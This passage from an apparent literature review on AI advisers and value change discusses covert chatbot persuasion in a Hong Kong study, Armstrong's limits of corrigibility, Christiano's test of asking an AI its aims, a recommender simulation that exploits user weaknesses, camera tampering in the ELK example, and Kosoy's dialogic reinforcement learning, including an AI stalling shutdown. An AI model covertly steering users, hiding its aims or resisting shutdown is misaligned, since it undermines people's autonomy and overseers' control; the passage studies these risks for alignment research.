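Knowing the chatbot's aim might not have protected the Hong Kong participants from being persuaded. When Costello and colleagues warned people that an AI would try to talk them out of a conspiracy theory, it changed their beliefs almost as much as it did without the warning. But someone who knows which view a chatbot is arguing for can ask for the other side or end the conversation. The Hong Kong participants agreed to talk to a chatbot but had no chance to accept or refuse its aim.

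*AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (Enríquez, Pei and Pentland, 2026) similarly argues that AI should improve how citizens reason without influencing what they conclude, and that pressure towards a particular conclusion violates people's autonomy. The Hong Kong chatbot clearly fails this test. The Stanford assistant does much better, since it wasn't instructed to change anyone's views. But the project's registration lists compromise as a primary outcome, and a compromise is a kind of conclusion. If a developer trained an assistant to do well on that measure, it could learn to ask whichever questions made each person more moderate. It would then be pushing people towards a conclusion, much as the Hong Kong chatbot did, even without instructions to do so.

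### Does moderation mean better thinking?

People can move towards the middle for good or bad reasons. Suppose two people both rate their support for gun restrictions at +5. After a conversation with an AI, one can explain the best argument against restrictions, still finds it unconvincing, and stays at +5. The other gets tired of the questions and moves to +2. A measure of moderation would count this as three points of progress for the second person and none for the first.

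Being in the middle of a scale also doesn't make a view more likely to be right. In the United States of the 1850s, someone halfway between abolishing slavery and extending it was not wiser than an abolitionist. The midpoint also depends on the question. A person who wants to allow abortion up to 15 weeks looks permissive on a question about a 6-week limit and restrictive on one about a 24-week limit.

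The chatbot in the Hong Kong study pushed almost every rating towards the middle, so a researcher looking only for reduced extremity would have counted its covert persuasion as a success.

Other evidence suggests that some of the Stanford participants were thinking better. They considered more perspectives, and those who had rarely talked to the other side changed their views most, as you would expect if the considerations were new to them. The large effect on abortion could mean that people were discovering agreement that already existed. But low confidence and a readiness to follow political leaders also describe people who are easy to influence, so the pattern fits both explanations. It would help to know whether people could state the opposing view more accurately afterwards, and whether those who didn't change their views had learned as much as those who did.

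Hruschka and Appel (2026) show why it is worth measuring more than people's positions. They compared two chatbots that argued against people's political views. One argued firmly, while the other accepted other opinions and asked questions. People held less extreme views after receiving counterarguments than after a non-political chat. With the more accepting chatbot, they also felt warmer towards people who disagreed with them, recognised more limits to their own knowledge, and were more willing to talk across party lines.

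Another approach compares a change in people's views with one produced by a process they already trust. Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?* describes DeliberationBench, which compares the opinion shifts caused by AI models with those in deliberative polls, where a representative group of citizens discusses an issue with the help of trained facilitators. The results for six leading models suggest that AI and the polls push people in the same directions on average, though their influence differed in another respect, possibly because the models were too agreeable. This is a more demanding standard than moderation because it allows for people becoming more extreme. But it assumes that deliberative polls improve people's opinions, and it applies to groups, so it can't show whether a particular person's change was good.

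### Lasting changes and good changes

The changes the Hong Kong chatbot caused were still there after two weeks, while the Stanford assistant's effects had partly faded after a month. This does not show that the Hong Kong chatbot helped people more, because a lasting change is not necessarily a better one. The different intervals also make a direct comparison unfair.

People may keep a changed view because they found a good argument for it, or because they never met anyone who disputed it. The Hong Kong participants were rating the same events for the third time, so some may have remembered their last answer and repeated it. In the earlier example of the two jobs, someone whom an AI misled about Job A's commute may believe the mistake for years, because they take Job B and never travel to Job A.

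Good changes can also fade. A person who has come to understand the other side of the abortion debate may return to friends and news sources that present only one side, and drift back to their old position within a month. How long a change lasts affects how much good or harm it does, but doesn't show whether the change is good or harmful.

Participants' endorsement of the change would be better evidence. At the follow-up, Teng and colleagues could have told participants which way the chatbot had pushed them, shown them the considerations it had left out, and asked them to rate again. Suppose someone had moved from 3 to 5 on the teacher with the ruler. If they stayed at 5 after hearing the case for leniency, and were content with how they had reached that rating, the change would look much more like reflection. If they went back to 3, the change had lasted only because they hadn't heard the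 other side.

### A tool for disagreeing in the open

Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue that moderation is a poor goal for the most divisive moral disagreements, though it may be reasonable for some political ones. Their paper, *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?*, is about disputes, such as those over abortion or immigration, where people's positions are part of their identity and the two sides start from different basic values. These disputes often have no principled middle ground. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues also argue that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after talking to an AI may have reconsidered, or may have been tired or deferring to a machine that seemed to know better.

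Their alternative draws on the nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill, who gave three reasons for listening to an opponent. The opponent may be right, partly right, or wrong, and even in the last case, arguing with them can help people understand why they hold their own view without changing it.

Hohnen-Ford and colleagues built a prototype called CONSIDER on this idea. It uses separate AI agents based on Llama 3, and a session has five stages:

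1. The user picks a topic and narrows it to something concrete, such as whether a particular action in a war was justified.
2. An agent asks what they believe, why, and how strongly. It writes a summary, which the user can correct.
3. Another agent writes a profile of someone who disagrees, with their core values, the commitments they won't give up and their main reason for rejecting the user's view.
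4. A third agent argues with the user from that profile. It also asks questions and tries to work out whether they disagree about facts or about which values should come first.
5. Other models analyse the transcript and show the user where the two sides agreed and differed, and which moral concerns came up.

The profile is complete before the argument starts so that the AI can't gradually soften the opposing view to please the user. Like the Hong Kong chatbot, CONSIDER argues against whatever the user thinks. But the user knows this from the start, and the system isn't instructed to change their position.

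CONSIDER has no results from users yet. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026 and discussed what could go wrong. Users might treat the conversation as a contest, become more entrenched in their views, find it distressing, or start to prefer arguing with an AI to arguing with other people. They might also rely on it to form their moral beliefs. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues think this last risk is greatest in the second stage, where users may gradually adopt the system's wording instead of their own. Asking users to confirm the summary is only a partial safeguard. In the moral graph trial, one participant accepted a card whose wording still covered religions she had refused to support.

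The fifth stage carries a similar risk. It includes a rating of the user's "epistemic humility", based on how far they acknowledged uncertainty and took counterarguments seriously. A user who wants a better rating could learn to sound less sure, which would restore some of the pressure towards moderation that the tool was meant to avoid. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues call for studies of whether people understand their own position and the opposing one better after using CONSIDER, and become more willing and able to discuss such issues with others.

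## The charity adviser and the line between help and steering

CONSIDER needs a user who already has a view to argue about. Someone with only vague ideas gives an AI adviser much more room to shape what they want. In *The limits of corrigibility*, Armstrong (2018) uses the example of such a person to argue that an AI can't reliably help people work out their values unless it already knows their true values. Armstrong roughly defines corrigibility as helping the user and keeping them in control.

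Armstrong begins with an easier case, in which an ageing billionaire is deciding how to divide his money among his grandnephews and asks his valet for the family photo albums. He won't have time to look through them all, so the valet could change the will by putting flattering pictures of one grandnephew on top. This would be steering, which means moving a person toward a view in a way they haven't agreed to and would object to if they saw it. A better valet would choose a representative selection, or ask the billionaire what he wants to judge his grandnephews by and pick photos relevant to that.

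Suppose the billionaire wants to give his money to charity. He has a few vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and he asks his assistant to teach him what to look for and then help him choose. The table shows some lessons the assistant could give, based on Armstrong's list. The results are invented.

| What the assistant emphasises | What the man comes to care about | Where the money goes |
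|---|---|---|
| How much good each charity does per dollar | Helping as many people as possible | Malaria nets |
| Administrative costs | Avoiding waste | A charity run by volunteers |
| The story of one sick child | Suffering he can picture | A children's hospital |
| The needs of his home town | Loyalty to his community | A local food bank |
| Conditions on factory farms | Animals | An animal welfare group |

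Every lesson could be accurate, and all of them fit the man's present values. By choosing a lesson, the assistant chooses both where the money goes and what kind of person will be giving it. Asking the man for his criteria won't help much, because he came to the assistant for help finding them.

### Why banning bad methods isn't enough

If an AI could talk anyone into anything during "a gentle and enjoyable one hour conversation", banning manipulative methods would change only how the man got to the AI's preferred charity. Armstrong thinks lies, threats, emotional abuse and slanted information are clearly wrong, and that an AI could plausibly learn to avoid them.

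Armstrong concludes that the assistant has to be judged by the outcome, by comparing what the man ends up valuing with what he ideally would have ended up valuing. To aim for the right outcome, the assistant must know his true values. Armstrong allows that it might need to know only a range of acceptable outcomes, or how the man's values depend on a fact that nobody has discovered yet. Even so, it would have to do almost all the work of finding out what he values, and Armstrong asks why it shouldn't then pursue those values itself.

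The man in the charity example has no firm view to overcome, so an ordinary lesson might be enough to settle what he cares about. The example therefore doesn't depend on an AI that can convince anyone of anything, and Hackenburg and colleagues' persuasion experiments show nothing close to that.

The assumption that he has true values for the assistant to find is more doubtful. Armstrong himself calls human values underdefined and contradictory. If people form many preferences while choosing, as Slovic argued, there may be no fact about the man that determines which row of the table is right for him. In that case, the assistant couldn't meet Armstrong's standard however much it knew. It could try to stay within a range of acceptable outcomes, but it would still be choosing for him within that range.

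### Asking the adviser what it is trying to do

In the discussion under the post, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano proposed asking what the AI is trying to achieve, rather than judging only its methods or its outcomes. If asked in advance whether he wanted his AI to make him value something without his knowledge, he would have said no, however pleasant the conversation was.

Christiano proposed a way to check:

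1. The person asks the AI what it is trying to achieve in the conversation.
2. If it answers that it wants them to believe something in particular, they tell it that they don't want this, and it changes its behaviour.
3. If its answer seems incomplete or false, they ask related questions and look for inconsistencies.

An AI that wanted to hide its aim would have to lie outright, ignore a direct instruction or keep up a complex deception. Christiano considered each a more blatant failure than a slanted conversation. He hoped that a series of such tests could separate an AI behaving well from one working to deceive its user, with no unclear cases in between. He acknowledged that nobody yet knew exactly what corrigibility was or how to train an AI to have it.

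Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, applied a similar idea to the charity example. Shah would call it incorrigible for the assistant to get the man to focus on administrative costs because this makes charities easier for the assistant to evaluate. If the assistant brings up the same costs because it has noticed that the man is frugal, Shah thinks it is behaving well. The two conversations could be word-for-word identical, so a ban on certain methods could never allow one and forbid the other.

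This answers part of Armstrong's argument. Nobody, including the man himself, needs to know his true values to object to an adviser with a hidden aim. If someone had asked the Hong Kong chatbot Christiano's question, it would have had to admit its hidden aim, evade the question or lie.

Armstrong replied that this was the best version of corrigibility he had seen, but that it relied heavily on the AI giving informative answers, and it is easy to mislead someone with true statements. An assistant that was slanting the photos could say it was trying to help the billionaire write his will to the best of his abilities, as its programming specified. Armstrong pointed out that this "wouldn't even be a lie". He also thought the test helped little when the AI had to work out the person's preferences, as in the charity example.

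*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes getting an AI to report what it knows as an open problem. Three years earlier, Christiano had proposed a test that depends on much the same kind of honesty. The paper uses the example of a hypothetical AI that predicts what cameras will show and searches for plans whose results look good. Some plans would tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The prediction model may contain information about what is really happening, but people watching the screen wouldn't have it.

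### An honest adviser with a slight bias

Wei Dai, who also writes about AI alignment, described an adviser that would pass the test. It openly and sincerely tells the user that it thinks they should probably value something they currently don't, and offers to go through the main arguments for and against. But its understanding of moral philosophy is slightly biased, so it gives some kinds of argument too much weight. It also works hard to make the arguments easy to understand, which makes them very convincing. The user can ask as many questions as they like, get honest answers to all of them, and still adopt a mistaken value.

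The charity adviser might overrate arguments that come with numbers. It would then always present malaria nets more clearly than the food bank, while truthfully saying that it only wanted the man to understand his options.

Christiano accepted that this could happen. People can also reach wrong moral conclusions by thinking alone, and he wasn't hoping for an AI that made moral error impossible. An AI that tried to help would know it might be wrong, and would be cautious about commitments the user couldn't undo. Dai answered that he wanted something more modest, an AI as competent at moral philosophy as at science and persuasion, so that its ability to convince people didn't exceed its judgement.

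The comparison with thinking alone also leaves out how many people might use the same adviser. A million people reflecting separately would make different mistakes, and some would notice the others' errors. If they all consulted an adviser that gave too much weight to numbers, they would tend to share that mistake.

Dai also worried that small errors could accumulate. Suppose the man has 100 conversations with his adviser, and each one shifts the importance he gives to a cause by one point. If every shift is equally likely to go up or down, most cancel out and he typically ends up about 10 points from where he started. If they all go the same way, he ends up 100 points away. If 60 go up and 40 go down, he still moves 20 points in the adviser's direction.

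Armstrong ends *The limits of corrigibility* by suggesting some partial remedies, such as removing an AI's incentive to manipulate people in certain ways and using a second AI to expose a plan's hidden drawbacks. He expects that, at best, these would turn manipulation into a random walk, like the case where the shifts mostly cancel. That would be a large improvement in this example, though the man would still end up somewhere he hadn't chosen.

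Dai's remaining objection fits the charity example most closely. Christiano wanted an AI to help people's values change in the way they want, leaving them no worse off than if they had reflected normally. But a person may have little idea how they want their values to change. The AI's own habits would then largely determine the change, and the result could be very different from what the person would have reached alone. The billionaire asked to be taught but expressed no preference between the lessons in the table, so the AI can't choose one based on how he wants his values to change.

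Christiano agreed that this problem and the others Dai had raised were real and that corrigibility alone wouldn't solve them. He considered them much less urgent than getting an AI to try to help at all. He also thought that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries had plausibly done more than AI would to alter people's values in ways they didn't endorse. Dai expected AI to have a greater effect than other technologies, because superintelligent systems would probably mediate almost all human interaction.

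### Letting the man choose the lesson

Shah suggested that the assistant would ideally tell the man all the ways it could see of convincing him and ask which he would endorse. With the lessons in the table, it would explain that it could start with cost-effectiveness, one child's story, his home town and so on, and that each might leave him caring about something different.

This would help even if the man had no view beforehand, because it would give him something concrete to react to, just as the shoppers in CoShop could judge a boot only when they saw one. He could also refuse a direction before the conversation took him there, a chance the Hong Kong participants never had.

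But the list can steer him too. The assistant decides what to include and how to describe it, and both affect people's choices even when every description is complete. The same lesson could sound like a trick if it is called "the story of one sick child" and like good advice if it is called "getting to know the people you would help". The man also has to choose a lesson before he has learned anything from it, so he could sample several before settling on one. Researchers could show the list to different people in different orders to test whether the order affects what they pick.

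Shah saw the list as an ideal rather than a requirement. He thought nearly any of the lessons would be acceptable if the assistant had no ulterior motive, though he agreed that this would be hard to test.

### Which version of the man is in charge

In another variation on the will, Armstrong's billionaire is becoming senile. He wants to decide as he would have in his prime, but he denies how far he has declined and misremembers what he used to be like. The valet could follow the man as he is, as he was, or as he imagines he was. The same difficulty arises whenever an adviser changes what someone wants, even if that person is healthy.

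Dai asked whether a corrigible AI should answer to the original user, with the beliefs and values they had at the start, or to the current one. Christiano chose the current user because of what he calls a basin of attraction, in which an AI that is slightly wrong about what its user wants will accept corrections and get closer to it, and those corrections have to come from the user as they are now.

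This process fails if the adviser answers to the man as he was on Monday, before the lessons. Suppose that by Friday the adviser has talked him into a mistaken value. He would have objected on Monday, but now he accepts the value and sees nothing to correct. Strict loyalty to his Monday views would also make teaching pointless. If he learned about waterborne disease and came to care about clean water, the adviser would have to ignore this because he hadn't cared about it on Monday.

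Answering to the man as he is on Friday avoids both problems but creates another, because the adviser can now change the preferences he uses to correct it. Once it has persuaded him that overheads are what matter, he will approve of its advice about overheads, and his corrections will keep it giving that advice. Christiano accepted this, since users and other forces in the world also change people's values. He said the aim was for the AI to change them in the way the user wants.

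One way to combine the two is to let Monday's man decide how he may change but not what he concludes. He might ask to hear the best case against every charity and not to be shown any photographs of children. Friday's man would be free to prefer any charity, but a preference that depended on breaking those rules wouldn't count. This doesn't solve Dai's problem of the person who has no rules to give, and the adviser could also talk someone who has rules out of them one at a time.

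His approval on Friday doesn't by itself show that the adviser helped rather than steered him. In a 2026 post on manipulation, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes notes that a successfully brainwashed person would be happy in hindsight to have been brainwashed, so ideally the person should judge the change beforehand. But on Monday the man can't yet understand some of the reasons he might have by Friday.

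### Values, weaknesses and power

An adviser that first learned someone's true values, as Armstrong's argument requires, would also gain power over that person. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, treat behaviour as the product of a person's values and their irrationalities, the ways they fail to act on those values. Learning about either makes the person more predictable, and therefore easier for an AI to manipulate.

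If the billionaire donates after seeing a picture of a sick child, his behaviour alone can't show whether he cares deeply about sick children or just can't resist sad pictures. To tell which, an AI needs extra assumptions about, for example, which of his reactions he would want to be without. Until its developers have supplied the right assumptions, it may predict him well without reliably serving his values.

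Gorman and Armstrong illustrate the danger with a simulated video recommender. Every day it picks one of 1,000 videos, and it succeeds if the user watches to the end. Five features of each video concern the user's preferences, such as genre and storyline, and five concern tricks, such as cliffhangers. The chance that the user finishes a video is

*e*^(−*a* − *b*)

where *a* is the squared distance between the video and the user's preferences, and *b* is the squared distance between its tricks and the ones the user is susceptible to. The benefit to the user is 10 − 100*a*, compared with 0 for doing something else.

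Suppose one video suits the user's tastes (*a* = 0.05) but does little to exploit their weaknesses (*b* = 0.6). They have a 52% chance of finishing it and would gain 5 points. Another suits their tastes less (*a* = 0.15) but exploits their weaknesses well (*b* = 0.05). They have an 82% chance of finishing that one and would lose 5 points, but the recommender picks it.

Across 150 simulated users, those with a recommender that was given both their preferences and their weaknesses finished about 77% of its videos but lost an average of 2.4 points. With a recommender that always chose the video they would like best, users finished only 46% but gained about 3 points on average. A recommender given only their preferences at the start did less harm at first, then more as it inferred their weaknesses from what they watched. One given only their weaknesses at the start did the most harm at first.

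Gorman and Armstrong conclude that an AI does better to learn people's values directly than to learn their biases and deduce their values from behaviour. Their figures come from a formula they made up, and the harm depends on the recommender's goal as well as its knowledge. Users' tastes also never change in their model, whereas a charity adviser could use what it knew about people to change their tastes. In Hackenburg and colleagues' short political conversations, personal information made chatbots hardly more persuasive, but an adviser that had known someone for years might learn far more about what persuades them.

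### What later work has answered

No one in these later discussions offers a complete list of bad methods. Armstrong's claim that this leaves only outcomes to judge by is weaker, because Christiano and Shah showed that an adviser's aims can matter too. But their answer works only if the adviser reports its aims honestly and the man has some view about how he wants to change.

Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, cites Armstrong's post for hard cases of helpfulness and adds one of his own, in which an AI considers whether to talk an unhappy religious fundamentalist out of their faith. What people mean by "corrigible" includes reasons both for and against doing this. Byrnes worries that an AI trained to value such a fuzzy concept could extend it to new situations in ways that people would find badly wrong.

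His later post, *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), reviews attempts to separate good counsel from manipulation and concludes that the problem remains unsolved. In one attempt, which is close to Christiano's idea, the AI would provide relevant information without caring what the person ends up wanting. Byrnes objects that nobody can teach something new and difficult without caring whether the student understands it. A good teacher notices confusion and looks for a better explanation. Because beliefs and desires are so closely connected, this kind of teaching also changes what people want, which is how Dai's biased adviser did its damage.

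Another researcher, Max Harms, proposes training an AI with corrigibility as its only goal, as he explained in an interview with Robert Wiblin. Training would reward behaviour such as accepting shutdown or giving up power. It is much less clear what to reward when someone asks for help with their values. According to Byrnes, Harms doesn't know how to formally define the difference between counsel and manipulation, and as a stopgap would penalise an AI for either. Harms has clarified that he means changes to people's ultimate values, not their plans, so the AI could still tell someone that a shop was closed. It could presumably tell the billionaire what a charity spends on administration, but it couldn't help him decide how much that should matter.

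Byrnes suspects that no precise definition exists. He thinks people see a choice as someone's own when it seems to start with that person's free will, as if nothing had caused it, and as manipulated when it seems to start with someone else's. An AI that could predict how the billionaire would respond to every lesson would see that each lesson causes what he later wants, so it would not find the idea that some of the resulting choices are truly his very useful.

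Some readers of the post thought this too pessimistic. One pointed out that deception can be defined without reference to free will, as giving someone false beliefs that lead them to serve your aims. Another proposed telling the AI not to do anything its user would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases for a person to decide, though this helps only if the AI reports the cases that matter. A third replied that an AI with its own aims might influence people in ways they wouldn't recognise as manipulation during the conversation, but would have rejected if they had seen the whole exchange from outside.

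Under another proposal, the AI would consider all the actions open to it and the future selves they would lead to, and act only if those selves approved on the whole, so no single version of the person would be in charge. One reader, unsure of the details, traced this idea to an appendix of Christiano and colleagues' report. For the billionaire, the AI would ask the five men in the table about each lesson, after honestly telling them what had happened in the other cases. It wouldn't give the lesson about the sick child if only the man who had heard it approved.

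The reader also described a case where the result depends on how the future selves are weighted. Suppose one powerful experience would make someone care one point more about cats, and no experience would do the same for dogs. Giving equal weight to the futures with and without that experience moves that person half a point towards cats. But someone has to decide that the weights should be equal, and which future selves are too misguided to include. These are judgements about what counts as a good way to change, and the billionaire hasn't made them yet.

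## Dialogic reinforcement learning and the user who changes their mind

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who leads research at CORAL and directs AI research at ALTER, introduced dialogic reinforcement learning as the alignment scheme she then found most promising. In reinforcement learning, a system learns to act so as to earn as much reward as possible. In Kosoy's scheme, the reward is whatever the user values, and the system learns about it by asking the user. The scheme also formally specifies which version of the user the system should serve. At each moment it serves the user as they are then, and the user's beliefs at that moment determine how far it should defer to who they will be later.

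### Questions in two languages

The AI keeps a formal model of the world, which covers what the AI can observe and do, what the user values, the conversation itself, and anything that might corrupt the user's answers, such as manipulation. The AI asks the user for the probability of some statement about this model, or for the expected value of some quantity in it, so the answers cover how the world works as well as what the user likes. The AI aims to do as well in the long run as anyone could who knew everything the user knows and believes.

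Formal questions about anything important would be far too long to read, so the AI attaches a plain-language translation and has to convince the user that it is accurate. In the example of the two jobs, the translation might be "How likely is it that you would give up $20,000 a year to avoid an hour on the train?" The user can reject the translation, or accept it and answer "70%". Once the user and the AI have agreed on what a phrase means, later questions can use it. The user can also ask the AI questions, which it translates into the formal language, giving reasons for and against its translation.

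A question can itself manipulate the person answering it. Kosoy's main protection is quantilization, which means choosing at random among the better options instead of always taking the best one. Suppose the AI can ask a million questions, 10,000 of them score well, and the highest-scoring one is a trap. An AI that always picks the top question asks the trap question every time, while one that picks at random from the 10,000 asks it once in 10,000 questions on average. This works only if useful questions are much easier to find than manipulative ones, as she assumes. To guard against misleading translations, she would also have the AI argue against them.

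Kosoy wants to assume little about the user's competence. A user may refuse to answer, contradict themselves or change their mind. The AI points out contradictions and asks the user to resolve them. In the first version of the scheme, the AI would believe the latest answer when a user changed their mind. Just before any irreversible step, it would ask for a committed answer and explain what each possible answer would lead to.

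### One person as many players

Trusting the user's latest answer doesn't specify the AI's goal. If a user updates their beliefs by the rules of probability, Friday's beliefs follow from Monday's beliefs and what the user learned in between, so Monday's beliefs can serve as a fixed standard for judging the AI. But people also change their minds in ways that break those rules, and then no single set of beliefs can serve as the standard.

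Kosoy therefore treats the person as many players in a game. Each player is the user as they would be after one possible history of what the AI has done and observed, with their own beliefs and reward function. Each player chooses the AI's next action, expecting later players to choose according to their own beliefs and reward functions. In an equilibrium, no player could do better by changing only their own choice.

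The AI's regret is its total shortfall from that equilibrium, summed over only the histories that actually occur. The shortfall at each history is the value that the player there expects from the equilibrium minus the value they expect from the AI's actual action, assuming equilibrium play afterwards. If the user updates by the rules of probability, or never updates, this total equals regret as ordinarily measured.

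Suppose it is Monday, and the user knows that Job A has an hour-long commute but is unsure how much they would mind it. They think it equally likely that they would lose 0.2 points or 0.5 points for each minute of commuting. The AI can accept a job for them now, or leave both offers open while they spend the week travelling the two routes, at a loss of 1 point.

| What the AI does on Monday | If a minute costs 0.2 | If a minute costs 0.5 | Average for Monday's user |
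|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts Job A | 8 | −10 | −1 |
| Accepts Job B | −2 | −5 | −3.5 |
| Waits, then accepts whichever job Friday's user prefers | 8 − 1 = 7 | −5 − 1 = −6 | 0.5 |

If Monday's user expects to know the right figure by Friday, the equilibrium is to wait. An AI that accepts Job A on Monday has a regret of 0.5 − (−1) = 1.5. Now suppose the AI waits, Friday's user decides that each minute subtracts 0.5 points, and the AI accepts Job A anyway. Monday's user has no complaint about the waiting, but Friday's user gets −10 when −5 was available, so the regret is 5.

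### Waiting or acting

The bottom row depends on Monday's user trusting Friday's. Suppose Monday's user thinks that a week on trains will leave them certain of one figure or the other, but that they will be right only with probability *q*. When Friday's user is right, the choice of job is worth 1.5 points on average, and when they are wrong it is worth −6. After subtracting the cost of the week, waiting is worth

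1.5*q* − 6(1 − *q*) − 1 = 7.5*q* − 7

Waiting beats accepting Job A straight away only if *q* is above 0.8. The AI therefore waits if the user gives their later self a 90% chance of being right, but accepts Job A on Monday if they say 60%, perhaps because a sunny week on the train would mislead them. Kosoy notes that the AI no longer needs to ask for a committed answer, because the user's beliefs about their own future judgement already determine when it should wait. Sometimes the AI could also predict Friday's answer and avoid the week's delay.

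In Kosoy's scheme, a user who knows that a hostile AI could take control of them already puts less trust in the answers they would give in that future, and the AI discounts those answers accordingly. An AI that simply predicted what the user would say after long reflection, and obeyed the prediction, might base it on such a future and then carry out the hostile AI's wishes.

Dialogic reinforcement learning depends heavily on the user's self-knowledge. A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety*, an outside review of her approach, similarly objects that one of her related schemes still needs people to give well-calibrated probabilities of success. Suppose the user puts *q* at 95% when it is really 60%. The AI waits, which is correct by the user's own beliefs, because waiting seems to be worth about 0.1 points. Waiting is really worth −2.5, which is 1.5 points worse than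 accepting Job A on Monday.

### Learning about a reward and changing it

Each player has their own reward function and may be unsure what it is, so Kosoy can distinguish two ways someone's apparent values can change. A "legitimate" modification improves the user's beliefs about their reward function, while an "illegitimate" one changes the reward function itself. The week on the trains was meant to be legitimate, and the AI had a reason to arrange it because Monday's user expected to choose better afterwards.

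The same calculation discourages the AI from changing the reward function. Suppose that on Monday the user knows a minute of commuting costs them 0.5 points, so they prefer Job B, at −5, to Job A, at −10. The AI could send them stories that make commuting by train seem pleasant, lowering the cost to 0.2. By Friday they would be happy with Job A, now worth 8 points. An AI scored on Friday's satisfaction would send the stories. Kosoy's AI is scored with Monday's reward function, which still puts Job A 5 points below Job B, so sending the stories adds 5 to its regret.

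The AI also can't repair the damage by overruling the new preference. Once the stories have changed the user's preference, the user as they are on Friday is a player too, and accepting Job B on their behalf would add another 8 − (−2) = 10. The AI does best if it never sends the stories.

But this penalises the choices that follow from a change in someone's values, and can leave the change itself unpenalised. Suppose the AI sends horror stories about trains instead, and each minute of commuting comes to lose the user 0.8 points. Friday's user still prefers Job B, as Monday's did, so Monday's user loses nothing and the regret is zero, even though the AI has made someone hate commuting for no reason. The regret would be above zero only if Monday's reward function included caring about what the user will come to hate. Welcome changes also go unrewarded, so the AI has no reason to help someone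 mind their commute less unless Monday's user already wants that.

### Whether a conversation can show the difference

Suppose the user says on Monday that the penalty for each minute is 0.5 points, talks with the AI during the week, and says on Friday that it is 0.2. The user's true penalty may have been 0.2 all along and they misjudged it on Monday, or it may have been 0.5 until the conversation changed it. Both explanations predict exactly the same words, so an AI that initially thought them equally likely should still think so after reading the transcript.

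More conversation helps only if the two explanations predict different answers to some further question. The obvious question to ask on Friday is "Were you wrong on Monday, or have you changed?" But people may not know, and whatever lowered the figure may also have altered their memory of Monday. It would be better to ask on Monday what a pleasant week on the train would prove, before the week can influence the answer. Evidence from outside the conversation could also help. For example, if the user has been taking slow trains for pleasure for years, they probably misjudged themselves on Monday.

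Kosoy's scheme partly avoids the problem, because the AI acts on what Monday's user believes and doesn't have to establish the truth. The AI should arrange the week if Monday's user thinks that enjoying the train would reveal a taste they already have, but not if they think the week would merely wear down their resistance. It could therefore treat two people with the same psychology differently, which seems right if the aim is to let people decide how they may change. The scheme is less useful to someone with no view on the question, like the man in the charity example.

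A deeper problem is that, if Slovic was right that people construct their preferences, there may be no true answer to how much a minute of commuting is worth to Monday's user, so no belief about it could become more accurate. Kosoy herself finds it plausible that only agents that use language have well-defined values, or at least values defined well enough to extrapolate beyond what the agent would do on its own.

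She also accepts that innocent questions can get different answers when the AI changes their order. She replies that incoherent beliefs have several equally plausible interpretations, and learning any one should be good enough. That would hardly satisfy the casino gamblers, since an AI that could go by either their choices or their prices would decide which bet they got.

### When the user is too complex to model

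Kosoy identifies a serious weakness in the regret guarantee. It holds only if the AI's starting assumptions allow for an accurate model of the user's beliefs. If those beliefs are too complex for the AI to model, the guarantee doesn't apply, and the AI could be capable of causing a catastrophe without being able to recognize that it shouldn't.

She therefore adds a condition on how much harm the AI may do compared with a fairly safe baseline, such as doing nothing or imitating a person. Choose any event *S* that the AI could observe, and compare two plans. One follows the baseline until *S* happens and the other follows the AI's learning method until *S* happens. From then on, both do whatever is best by the user's beliefs. The dangerousness of the learning method is

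(expected value of the baseline plan) − (expected value of the learning plan)

If the dangerousness is zero or negative, it does no harm on average to run the AI until *S*. In the job example, let *S* be the moment Friday arrives, and let the baseline be to leave both offers open while the user tries the routes. The baseline is worth 0.5 points. An AI that accepts Job A on Monday is worth −1, so its dangerousness is 1.5. An AI that finds the user a cheap rail pass, halving the cost of the week, is worth 1, so its dangerousness is −0.5.

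The event matters because an AI could destroy opportunities that a better AI could have used later, even if it does no visible damage now. For example, letting Job B's offer lapse does no visible damage on Monday. For users whose beliefs and preferences shift, Kosoy replaces the single comparison with a sum of shortfalls up to *S*, each judged by the user according to their beliefs and preferences at that moment.

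The condition also limits how an AI can respond to being switched off. If the user's stated beliefs favour shutdown, an AI with low dangerousness might stall briefly but wouldn't do anything irreversible to the user to prevent it. Kosoy contrasts this with the assistance game, which guarantees nothing when the AI cannot model the user accurately.

She thinks the condition is achievable because an AI can test its predictions without understanding the person. It draws questions at random from a fixed collection and checks whether it can predict the person's answers. If it gets 300 in a row right, there is about 95% confidence that it would get no more than about 1% of the collection wrong. It then takes only actions that this evidence shows to be safe, and otherwise stays with the baseline. This requires the user's answers to change slowly, which she concedes is probably unrealistic.

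Kosoy doubts that the condition can be met if the scheme needs debate, in which the user hears arguments against what the AI has told them. The AI can become certain of how someone will answer a question, but in the worst case it can't become certain that no rebuttal would change the answer. The user might still want Job B after 300 rebuttals and then change their mind after the 301st. This matters for considered preferences, which are supposed to survive good counterarguments. Leaving out debate would make the user's answers easier to predict, but it would also remove a protection against misleading translations.

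### Later work

Kosoy later proposed a related standard, the Hippocratic principle. Judged by the user's own beliefs, an AI shouldn't on average make things worse than if the user had handled them alone. Someone deciding whether to run such an AI or keep looking for a better design would expect to lose nothing by running it. For a person working out what they want, the standard compares the AI's help with thinking it through alone, much as Christiano compared an adviser's mistakes with those people make by themselves. Overconfident users are a problem here too, because the AI is again judged by the user's beliefs.

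She has also posed a simplified version of dialogic reinforcement learning as a starting point for theory. The AI doesn't know what the user believes. In each round, it either asks a question or takes an action that ends the game. A question can bring a numerical answer, bring no answer, or lose the game. The task is to find methods that need few questions and do nearly as well as an AI that knew the user's beliefs from the start. Those beliefs stay the same throughout, so even a full solution wouldn't cover a user who changes their mind.

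Kosoy's posts from May 2024 to April 2025 include video lectures on her wider research programme and work on infra-Bayesian bandits and decision theory. Infra-Bayesianism is a theory of learning in which the learner uses models that describe the world only partially, and plans for the worst case those models allow. It is a natural tool for an AI whose user is too complex to model fully, although Kosoy had already considered giving the AI partial models of the user's beliefs when she described the weakness in her regret guarantee, and warned that they might not be good enough.

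## Limits on how a system may change what a person wants

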